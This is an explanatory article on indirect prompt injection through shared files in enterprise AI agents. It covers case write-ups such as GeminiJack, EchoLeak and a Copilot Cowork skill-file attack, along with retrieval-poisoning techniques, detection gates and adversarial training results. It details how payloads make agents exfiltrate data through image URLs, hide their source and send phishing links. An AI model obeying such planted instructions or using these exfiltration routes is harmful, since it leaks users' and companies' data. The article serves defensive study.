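# Prompt injection through shared documents: how one poisoned file can hijack many AI agents, and how to limit the damage

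## Agents, shared documents and permissions: the background

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which the model treats an attacker's text as an instruction from someone entitled to give one. In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in a file, an email or a web page, and a model reads them while doing someone else's task. If a company lets many AI agents read the same folders, one such file can reach many of them.

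An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions as well as write text. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into a model, a planning module, a memory, a set of tools, an interface to other agents and the software that runs them all. The model receives its operator's standing instructions and a user's request, and writes a call to a tool, for example to open a file. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces an answer. Chu notes that tool results usually enter the input without any explicit mark of how far to trust them.

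Agents of this kind are now common in large companies. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) bases its figure on the company's telemetry about agents built with two of its products. The figure therefore counts companies that have such agents and is weak evidence of how heavily they use them. Salesforce, which also sells agents, surveyed 1,050 IT leaders and found an average of 12 agents per organisation, half of them running in isolation from other agents. Agents that never exchange messages can still open the same folder.

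### How a shared document reaches a model

Most simply, an agent opens a file because a user named it or the task requires it. A file's contents can also reach an agent through retrieval, in which a system searches a document store and places the matching passages in the model's input. According to Microsoft, its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, uses an index of the text files that an organisation keeps in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. The index represents text as vectors (lists of numbers), arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When a user types a request, Copilot searches the index, adds relevant passages to the request and sends the enlarged text to the model. A search for a colleague's praise of a vendor can therefore find a message that contains the word "excited" but not the word "praise". The user does not choose the retrieved file and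 may not know that it exists.

Copilot returns only passages from files that the user already has permission to open. This permission check does not establish who wrote a passage or whether it contains instructions. Copilot indexes new files on shared SharePoint sites once a day but picks up changes to already indexed files immediately, so an attacker may reach readers sooner by editing an existing document than by uploading a new one.

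Connectors are a third route. They let one company's AI product read files held in another company's system. A Microsoft white paper describes two designs. A federated connector fetches content on demand, and the document store checks permissions at that moment. A synced connector copies files, or text taken from them, into the AI vendor's own store and searches the copy. If an employee loses access to a file, the copy can keep the old permissions until the next sync. Microsoft wrote the paper to compare Copilot favourably with its rivals, but copying causes this delay whichever vendor does it. If someone repaired a poisoned document, the copy would presumably still contain the poisoned version until the next sync.

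One agent may use all these routes at once. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and then shares. These agents can draw on attached files, connected apps, their own memory and messages in a Slack channel.

### One channel for instructions and data

However a passage reaches the model, the software joins it to the operator's instructions and the user's request in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The software adds labels to show which parts came from the operator, the user or a tool, but the labels are part of the same sequence, and nothing outside the model forces it to follow them.

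Engineers have removed this flaw from other technologies. The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as the voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that a 1980s standard solved the problem by moving control commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers now define the command first and pass the outside text separately, so the database engine cannot interpret that text as a command.

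In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C writes that language models do not separate commands from data as a database engine does. A model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction to approve the application. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C expects that with language models they can only reduce the risk and the harm.

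Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish text by its role. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when they were correctly labelled. When the whole conversation was labelled as user text, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. Style also outweighed the label when text in a user's style carried a tool's label.

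Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the classifier measured the least to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but a separate experiment suggests that style is a cause. When the researchers removed the imitated style from forged reasoning but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Labels can still make attacks fail more often, but they cannot guarantee that an attack will fail. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats them as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

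*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that a model will read while doing another person's task. The hidden instructions are the payload, and a file that contains them is a poisoned document. A hijacked agent is one that has followed a payload, since a model may read a payload and ignore it.

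### Whose permissions an agent uses

What a hijacked agent can do depends on its permissions, which companies grant in two main ways. Under delegated access, the agent acts with the permissions of the user it serves. If an analyst asks an assistant to summarise the week's project notes, for example, the assistant can open only files that the analyst could open. In Microsoft's documented version, the user signs in and the application receives a token, a temporary digital pass. The agent's software exchanges this token for another that carries both the agent's identity and the user's permissions.

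A service identity is an account that belongs to an agent or a group of agents rather than to a person. An agent that compiles a status report every night and emails it from its own mailbox needs such an account because nobody is signed in when it runs. Microsoft lists scheduled tasks, monitoring and sending mail from an agent's own mailbox among the normal uses for these accounts. Administrators decide what each account can access.

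A single product can use both. When someone runs one of OpenAI's workspace agents in ChatGPT, the agent can use that person's own connection to an app, if the app supports it. In Slack, the same agent generally uses a connection that belongs to the agent or that its builder set up, because Slack cannot pause the run while each person signs in. The agent can therefore read the same file with different permissions depending on where someone runs it.

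Neither arrangement is safer in every case. With delegated access, the potential harm from a hijack depends on the user's permissions, so a finance director's assistant can reach far more than an intern's. With a service identity, the potential harm is the same whoever triggers the agent, and the agent may reach files that the person making the request can't open. Sharing an account between agents increases the exposure further. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project use one identity. Microsoft advises customers to treat that identity as having a broader blast radius, which is the harm a hijack can still do despite every enforced control.

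### A small permission graph

A permission graph is a map of which agents can read, write or send through which resources. A simple one might show two folders, Projects and Finance, as boxes and three agents as circles. An arrow from a folder to an agent means the agent can read the folder, and an arrow from an agent to a folder means the agent can write there.

The first circle is the analyst's assistant, with one arrow coming down from Projects. The second is the finance director's assistant, with arrows coming from both folders and a third leading off the page, because it can send email outside the company. The third circle is the nightly reporting agent, which has its own service identity. One arrow runs to it from Projects, and another runs from it to Finance, where it files its report. It sends no email in this example.

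Suppose an outside contractor, who can write to Projects and do nothing else, leaves a poisoned document there. All three agents can read it. If the payload hijacks the analyst's assistant, the analyst may get a false summary, but the assistant cannot send anything out. The director's assistant, if hijacked, could mail financial records to a stranger, and the reporting agent could write false figures into Finance, a folder the contractor cannot open. In both of these cases, the contractor would be using permissions that were granted only to the agents.

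The graph shows what is possible but not how likely it is. An agent may never retrieve the file, or may read it and carry on with its task.

### Fan-out

Fan-out occurs when one poisoned document reaches many agents, each acting with its own permissions. An attacker who targets a single agent usually has a particular victim and set of permissions in mind. With fan-out, the attacker writes the document once, and anyone whose question matches it during ordinary work brings it into an agent's input. Because the agents have different permissions, the same sentence may have no effect on one agent and cause another to expose payroll data.

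An attacker may need very little access. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can only submit a product review or a support ticket that later enters a company's knowledge base. Any user whose query retrieves that text is exposed. Filters that inspect only what the user typed will miss the injected text.

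The attacker also does not need to know who the readers are. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with assistants that recommend products and services. A provider wrote one set of directions in advance, with no information about any user, and each assistant filled in the personal details from its own user's private context. Compared with neutral text, the directions made simulated users choose the provider's option more often, by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments. The results show that one text can suit many readers, but the percentages do not apply to data theft in a company, because the users were language models and the harm was a skewed choice. Wang and colleagues also distinguish permission to publish content from authority to direct the agent that reads it. A shared folder blurs the two, because anyone who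 can edit a file there can try to direct every agent that opens it.

A poisoned file can reach many agents in two ways. In the first, they each read the original file. Each hijack may end with the agent's session, but the file remains and can hijack the next agent that reads it. The agents need only read access, and the attack can reach only those able to open the file.

In the other form, a hijacked agent copies the payload into a new file, a message or a stored memory, and other agents read the copy. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, describing a model that writes the payload into a memory shared between applications. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, ranks injections by how far they can spread: within one session, into one agent's lasting memory, directly to another agent, or into shared storage that any number of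 agents may read. The hijacked agent needs write access somewhere, and the payload has to survive copying. In the example above, the reporting agent could copy the contractor's payload into its report in Finance. An agent that can read only Finance could then pick up the payload, even though it can't read the contractor's file. Deleting that file from Projects would not remove the payload from the report.

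### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. If any of the three capabilities is removed, this kind of theft fails. The way to send data out is the easiest to overlook because it need not be email. Stolen text can also be carried in the web address of an image that the agent's software loads or a link that the user clicks.

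Only the director's assistant has all three in the example. Projects counts as untrusted content as soon as an outsider can write to it, which is easy to miss because both folders are internal and look trustworthy. The reporting agent has no outward channel but can still corrupt the accounts. Willison's test doesn't cover that risk because it concerns theft, not sabotage.

Many useful agents meet all three conditions. McKerchar argues that the danger comes from the very abilities companies want in an agent, which are to read their data, understand outside material and act on it. It is less certain how often attackers exploit this. Researchers have shown such thefts in many commercial products, but McKerchar judged in 2026 that the best-known cases were still demonstrations. McKerchar also cited a Google study that found malicious attempts on public web pages had risen 32% in three months.

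There are four competing approaches to the problem. The first is to train models to resist injected instructions, and the second is to limit what each agent may do. The third is to track where text came from and restrict its influence accordingly, and the fourth is to treat shared files as carriers of an infection and contain it. Their proponents disagree about which permission graphs make the damage worse, whether anyone can estimate in advance how far it would spread, and whether defenders can stop an attack once it is in the files.

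## How one poisoned document gets read and obeyed

A poisoned document does no harm until an agent reads it and acts on it. First, a search index has to include the file, and someone's request has to retrieve it. The model then has to follow the injected instructions, and it usually has to call a tool. To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to get it out of the system.

### GeminiJack

In 2025 the security company Noma found a flaw that let an attack pass through every step. It affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for companies, and Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud search product. Noma named the attack GeminiJack.

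An attacker only had to share a Google Doc with someone at the target company, or send an email or a calendar invitation. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes an example from Noma in which the Doc is about budgets and arrives without a notification. The attack begins when "any employee" asks Gemini Enterprise to show the company's budgets. The search then retrieves the attacker's Doc, and its hidden text enters the model's input even if the employee never opens the file.

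The payload contained an instruction to run a second search. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, the model answered the employee and also searched Gmail, Calendar and Docs for whatever the attacker had named, such as emails from the sales department. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains that a company chooses in advance which data sources the assistant can use, and the assistant keeps that access for every later query. A question about budgets therefore ran with access to mail and calendars as well.

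The model then put the results into the web address of an image on the attacker's server and included the image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee's browser requested that address, which sent the stolen text to the attacker's server. The employee still received the budget information.

Noma reported the flaw to Google in June 2025 by most accounts, though SecurityWeek gives May. Google had fixed it by November, and Noma published its findings on 8 December. Google confirmed that Noma's description was accurate. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise and changed how both products work with their retrieval and indexing systems. Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, so outsiders can't tell which step the fix blocks or whether an attack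 built differently would still work.

### Getting the file into the index

Placing the file is usually the easy part, because outsiders send companies documents, emails and invitations every day. GeminiJack required no other access. Some earlier demonstrations assumed an attacker with slightly better access. ConfusedPilot, a 2024 study by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, showed that someone who can add a document to the files Microsoft 365 Copilot searches can corrupt its answers. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) cites a similar result from the security company Zenity, whose researchers used a single crafted document to make Copilot confidently state false facts. An attacker who only wants a false answer needs fewer steps, because the attack requires no tool call and no way to send data out of the company.

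A company can stop the attack at this point by keeping outside material out of the index. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend the milder measure of never joining text from external senders directly to a user's query and internal documents. They concede that an assistant with this restriction may miss relevant information. That could be a considerable drawback, since employees often need to ask about a customer's email or a supplier's contract.

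The alternative is to admit outside material and scan it for injected instructions. Microsoft's scanner failed to catch EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that researchers at Aim Security developed in early 2025. According to the discoverers' account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), they worded the malicious email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, which made it look like ordinary office correspondence. Ravia adds that good collections of real attacks are scarce, so developers have little to train such scanners on.

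In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a much better result with a small detector. Trained on a modest set of attack examples, it scored 97.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. None of the ready-made defences they tried worked against every attack. The detector's score comes from known attack methods in product search, so it is weak evidence about an email like EchoLeak's, which its authors wrote to resemble normal business text.

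### Retrieval by an ordinary query

Most poisoned documents would probably not be retrieved without special effort from the attacker. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) put a plain payload into 11 public test collections, on subjects from finance to medicine, and ran ordinary queries, none of which retrieved it. Many earlier studies could not have revealed this problem because they assumed that the malicious text was already in the model's input. In some of them, for example, the user explicitly asked about the latest email, which was the poisoned one.

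Vector search uses a program called an embedding model to turn the query and each passage into vectors, then scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's. A score near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. Only the highest-scoring passages reach the language model (the top five in this study), so a poisoned passage has to outscore the fifth-best genuine one. A bare command to ignore all other information scores badly because it has little in common with a question about travel expenses.

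Chang and colleagues solved the attacker's problem by dividing the malicious text in two. An "attack fragment" holds the payload, and a short "trigger fragment" in front of it serves only to raise the score. Let q be the query, D the attack fragment, x the trigger and E the embedding model. The attacker then looks for the x that maximises

cos(E(q), E(x + D)),

where x + D is the joined text. Nobody could try every possible ten-token trigger, so the researchers used a standard search procedure called the cross-entropy method. It draws a large batch of random triggers, keeps the best-scoring fifth, makes their tokens more likely in the next batch, and repeats. The attacker needs no access to the company's other documents or to the internals of the embedding model. Access to the paid interface through which customers submit text for embedding is enough. With OpenAI's embedding model, one trigger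 cost $0.21.

The researchers added one poisoned document per query, and triggers of five to ten tokens brought it into the top five results for nearly every query in seven of the 11 collections. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens, and success there typically exceeded 80%. The attack did about as well among 5.4 million documents as among a few thousand, but it was less likely to succeed when it had to compete with highly relevant documents. In MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine passage scored about 0.82 where the attack failed, compared with an average of 0.75 where it succeeded. So a company is most exposed on questions that its own files answer poorly.

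Simple countermeasures achieved little. Rewording the user's query usually lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points, and an attacker who prepared for several rewordings regained the lost success. Another defence rejects text that a language model rates as improbable, because optimised triggers often read like gibberish. Repeating the malicious text defeated this defence, because the model then rated the poisoned document as more probable than genuine ones.

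However, these experiments favour the attacker in several ways. The researchers tuned each document to the exact wording of one query. They did not test hybrid search, which combines vectors with keyword matching, or reranking, in which another model reorders the results before the language model receives them. An attacker may also need to know which embedding model the target uses. Triggers built with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family succeeded for only 10% of queries against OpenAI's model, although triggers built with OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 74% across the models tested.

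Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* that an attacker who knows only part of a query's wording can still get a poisoned document retrieved. They planted five poisoned documents for each query in a collection of scientific abstracts and searched it with a hybrid system. On 162 longer queries, they gave the attacker two words picked at random from the query, about a fifth of its meaningful words. At least one poisoned document still reached the top ten for 39.5% of these queries. With four words, the figure rose to 89.5%. Hybrid search alone therefore did not keep poisoned documents out of the results, at least when the attacker could plant five per query.

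An attacker who knew the whole query could copy it into the document. In the same collection, a single file made this way reached the top ten results every time. Chang and colleagues found copying less dependable, partly because agents often rewrite a user's question before they search. In one of their tests with an email agent, copying the question brought the poisoned message into the top five in 56% of cases, while the optimised trigger always succeeded.

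Sung and colleagues also tested a filter that rejects any document containing too many of the query's words. A very high threshold removed files that copied the whole query, but an attacker who knew the rule could copy less of it. Lower thresholds caught more attacks but also discarded many documents users needed, since a good answer tends to share words with the question.

Someone who can edit an existing file may not need any of these techniques, because the file already ranks well for the questions people ask. But adding the payload can lower that ranking. Yin and colleagues took product descriptions that an online shop's search had ranked tenth, inserted seven kinds of attack and rebuilt the index. About a fifth of the altered descriptions no longer appeared in the search results. Plain commands to override the model's instructions did worst, with only 59% of the descriptions containing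 them still retrieved. Descriptions containing payloads that another language model had refined through trial and error stayed in the results 87% to 98.5% of the time. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) also found plain commands weak. Even with five malicious documents per question, they produced the attacker's chosen answer for only 2.4% to 10.4% of questions.

In the shop experiment, the reranker was a language model, so it read the attacker's text and could follow it. Yin and colleagues found that adding this reranker to a system with fixed retrieval results raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Passing on only the top five results reduced that increase by 4.6 points.

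### Documents that match many questions

A document tuned to one question can still reach many agents if many people ask that question, as is likely with budgets or expenses. Some attackers may prefer a document that agents retrieve whatever people ask, and research has moved in that direction. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) added five malicious texts for each target question to a store of millions and obtained the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. At five texts per question, an attack on a thousand questions would take five thousand texts. *UniC-RAG* (2025) instead optimised a small number of texts against many varied questions at once.

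The EchoLeak researchers used a cruder method, which Ravia calls "RAG spraying". RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for systems that answer from retrieved text. Such systems commonly split a long text into chunks and give each chunk its own vector. The researchers wrote one long email with sections on different office topics, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the payload in every section. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics. The method worked even though the researchers did not know which embedding model Copilot used.

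A more systematic approach exploits hubness, the natural tendency of a few vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions to lie among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Searches return these "hubs" far more often than ordinary items, and an attacker can create one deliberately. Habler and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a single item, crafted using only 100 queries, ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 queries. That experiment matched captions to images, so the figure probably overstates what a text file could do, because an attacker can adjust an image in tiny steps but has to build a document out of whole words.

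Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, did build hubs out of text, and tested a way to catch them before they enter the index. Their store held 100,000 documents, mostly on finance and medicine. For each new document, the gate calculates

h = (sample queries whose top ten the document would enter) / (all sample queries),

using 5,571 sample queries. It quarantines a document if h exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that the gate would stop about 1% of ordinary documents. At the main setting it caught every hub that they had computed directly as a vector. It caught 91% on average of those made from text, which were strings of real words and word fragments that did not form fluent sentences. The check added about 3% to the time needed to index a document.

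The gate also stops some genuine documents, because they are hubs too. It stopped 86% of the natural hubs, which the researchers defined as the 1% of documents that searches return most often. A company could not discard these files, so someone would have to judge them by other evidence, such as who wrote them. Pathak and Sharma do not cover documents aimed at a single query, such as the files that Chang and colleagues made. Those files would probably pass the gate, because each competes to be retrieved for only one question.

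Researchers disagree about whether scanning each subject separately helps to catch hubs that target one subject, such as medical advice. Habler and colleagues found that it caught every targeted hub that a scan of the whole store had missed. Pathak and Sharma found no benefit with any of five embedding models. They explain that these models place all subjects in roughly the same direction, so a text close to every question on one subject is also fairly close to questions on others. They allow that a subject far from the rest may be an exception. A company with one highly specialised archive might therefore still have reason to scan it separately.

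### Following the payload and calling a tool

Chang and colleagues used real emails from the energy company Enron to test whether an agent obeys a payload once it is in the input. They wrote ten questions that one employee might ask about the mailbox and planted a poisoned email for each. One payload told the agent to run a script that would send out the user's SSH keys, files that give access to other computers. A single agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ran the script in no more than 4% of trials. The same agent misused email far more often, sending a phishing link to all the user's contacts in at least 92% of trials.

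In a team of agents built on GPT-4o, the script ran in up to 80% of trials. The researchers suggest that the agent that runs code received the script from a teammate and never saw the email or the user's question, so nothing in its input looked suspicious. They had also rewritten the payload for the team, which may account for part of the difference.

A system can stop a hijacked agent at this step by withholding the tool or by asking a person to approve the call. Approval works only if it covers every action that could cause harm, and in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork it did not. Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's Microsoft 365 account, asks for approval before it emails or messages other people, but PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that it can message its own user without asking.

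PromptArmor, a security company, exploited this in 2026 with a poisoned skill file. A skill file contains instructions that a user uploads to teach the agent a task. Because the agent is supposed to follow these instructions, a model trained to ignore commands in ordinary documents might still obey a payload there. In the demonstration, the user uploads an 81-line skill with five malicious lines. When the user later asks for a review of the week's work, the agent loads the skill. It collects download links for the user's recent files, which work for anyone who has them, and puts them into the addresses of images in a Teams message to the user. When the user opens the message, loading the images sends the links to the attacker.

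The attack succeeded in all five trials, but that is too few to rule out a true success rate of little more than half. It also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the product's two models. That model searched more thoroughly for recent documents and leaked more of them. PromptArmor notes that users can schedule such a review to run repeatedly, in which case nobody is watching what the agent does.

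### How the data leaves

GeminiJack and the Cowork attack both sent data out through an image request. Microsoft had put controls on that route in Copilot, and EchoLeak shows how an attacker can get past several of them. According to Ravia, Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but its filter missed one less common way of writing them. The researchers used that format for an image, so the user would not have to click anything. The browser then refused to load the image, because Microsoft allowed Copilot's page to load images only from approved sites. One approved site belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch any address it received, so the researchers used it to send the data to themselves. Their email also told Copilot not to mention the email as a source.

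Anything in Copilot's input could have leaked this way, including the earlier conversation and files retrieved for the user's question. According to Ravia, neither administrator settings nor user caution could have prevented it. Microsoft fixed the service in May 2025, and the flaw was publicly disclosed in June as CVE-2025-32711.

The attack would have failed if Copilot had shown no outside images, or if the list of approved sites had excluded any that forward requests. For Copilot Cowork, administrators can block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, which makes the stolen links useless. PromptArmor warns that users then can't download, print or sync files from those sites, or open them in Word or Excel.

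Browser controls do not help if the agent makes the web request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. An email contained visually hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or their company's security logs.

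### Demonstrations and real attacks

Security researchers carried out all the product attacks described here. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a commercial product. Their timeline records no use by attackers, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores estimate how much damage a flaw could do, not whether anyone has used it. ShadowLeak was also a demonstration with no known victims, and the reports on GeminiJack describe only what an attacker could have done.

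The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that nobody has tried. An attack like EchoLeak hides its source and looks to the user like a broken image, and one like ShadowLeak may not appear in the victim's logs at all. Often only the vendor holds the records that would reveal an attack. McKerchar reported a rise in malicious attempts, but those were on public web pages, so they don't show whether anyone has tried to attack through files inside companies.

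The evidence that one file can hijack many agents is even more indirect. PromptArmor attacked one user's account, and Chang and colleagues used one employee's mailbox. Studies of hubs count the queries that retrieve a document, but they do not run many agents with different permissions to see how many obey it. Noma's statement that "any employee" could trigger GeminiJack is inferred from who could run the search, and most claims like it rest on the same inference. The inference is reasonable where many people can retrieve the file, but it gives only an upper limit on how many agents would obey it.

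## The view that models can be trained to resist

Not every agent that retrieves a poisoned file will obey it, and AI developers can make obedience rarer through training.

If no agent obeys the payload, it hardly matters how many agents can open the file or what they are allowed to do. In the earlier example, the finance director's assistant could keep its access to both folders and to outside email, because it would not act on the contractor's payload. The company would not need to map its permission graph or keep suppliers' documents out of the index. Companies already rely on people this way. A finance director can access the accounts and reads messages from strangers every day, and the company trusts the director not to send money just because a message says to. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the goal as an agent that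 people can trust like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

Training also has a practical advantage against shared files because a developer can replace the model behind many agents at once, as OpenAI did in December 2025 for everyone who used the agent in its Atlas browser. A more resistant model would ignore some of the poisoned files already in a company's folders, including ones nobody has found. OpenAI combines training with monitoring and other safeguards, but it disagrees with the other camps about how much protection training can provide.

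### Training against an automated attacker

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model during training and rewards it for continuing with the user's task. The result depends on the quality of the attacks. Skilled people write good ones, but too slowly to produce as many as training needs, so OpenAI trained a language model to write them.

OpenAI trained an attacking model for Atlas with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The attacker drafted an injection and sent it to a simulator, which returned the browser agent's likely reasoning and actions. The attacker revised and retested its draft several times before settling on a final version. One of its attacks was an email placed in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation in the user's name.

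OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker that trains alongside a varied group of defending models. Each practice scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a file, the body of an email or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. The attacker earns a reward for causing a real failure. A defender earns one for both resisting the attack and finishing its original task, since a model that refused all work would resist every attack but be useless. As the defenders improve, familiar attacks stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to find new ones.

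OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, a family of models from mid-2026. It has not released GPT-Red to the public. The company used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on text.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that forge the target model's reasoning, the same kind that Ye and colleagues studied. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections. OpenAI reports that the model lost no general ability and did not achieve these results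 by refusing legitimate requests.

The most impressive of these figures do not apply to shared documents, because they measure direct injection, in which the user types the hostile text. A poisoned document is an indirect injection. For indirect attacks in developer tools and browsing, OpenAI reports that its latest model scored above 97% on several benchmarks, so the failure rate could be many times higher than 0.05%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also points out this gap. A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks should do well against GPT-Red, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would do against an attacker who uses different methods.

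### The Gray Swan competition

Human attackers from outside the labs provide a separate check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan held, with $40,000 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States helped plan it or advised on it.

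Each of the 41 scenarios placed an agent in the middle of an ordinary task and let the competitor write one part of something the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or a web page. In one scenario, the agent sorts a user's mail, and the competitor's text has to make the agent mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read. Most scenarios required the agent to take the harmful action and give a final answer that did not reveal it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. Users of real agents usually see only the final answer, so an attack that passes both checks would probably go unnoticed.

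The 464 competitors made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded, or about 3%. Every model failed some of the time. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

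General ability explained little of this difference. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult science test, yet attackers succeeded against it only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training recipe matters more than raw ability. This supports the case for training, though the wrong kind of training may not help much. The competition included SecAlign, which Meta trained specifically to resist injections. SecAlign was one of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

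Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how often a single attack succeeds, because competitors had unusual advantages. They could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally run alongside their models. A real attacker who plants a file in a company's folders can see none of this and also has to get past the filters.

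The rates also depend on who is attacking, and the competition was open to beginners. OpenAI later had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. Nobody outside OpenAI has GPT-Red, but other groups with enough money could train something like it. The competition's figures are therefore a poor guide to what a well-equipped attacker could do, even if they overstate the danger from an ordinary one.

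### Results for newer models

Models have improved since the competition. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a further round of training against GPT-Red's successors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, reports 99.79% resistance to indirect injections, up from 96.23%. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of the earlier rate.

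Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions in 2026 and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% is about 40 times the failure rate in OpenAI's own test, partly because the attacker gets 15 tries and partly because the attacks were selected from a competition. Gray Swan's figure is probably more useful for a shared folder, where the attacker gets another try each time an agent reads the poisoned document.

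Another of OpenAI's tests is even closer to the shared-file case. An agent doing a browsing task could reach a message board that already contained instructions, apparently from other agents, to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of trials, although it had resisted almost all of GPT-Red's direct injections. Astra looked at the board but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not a normal failure rate. The result does show that a model can resist the attacks it was trained on and still fail against one that is framed differently.

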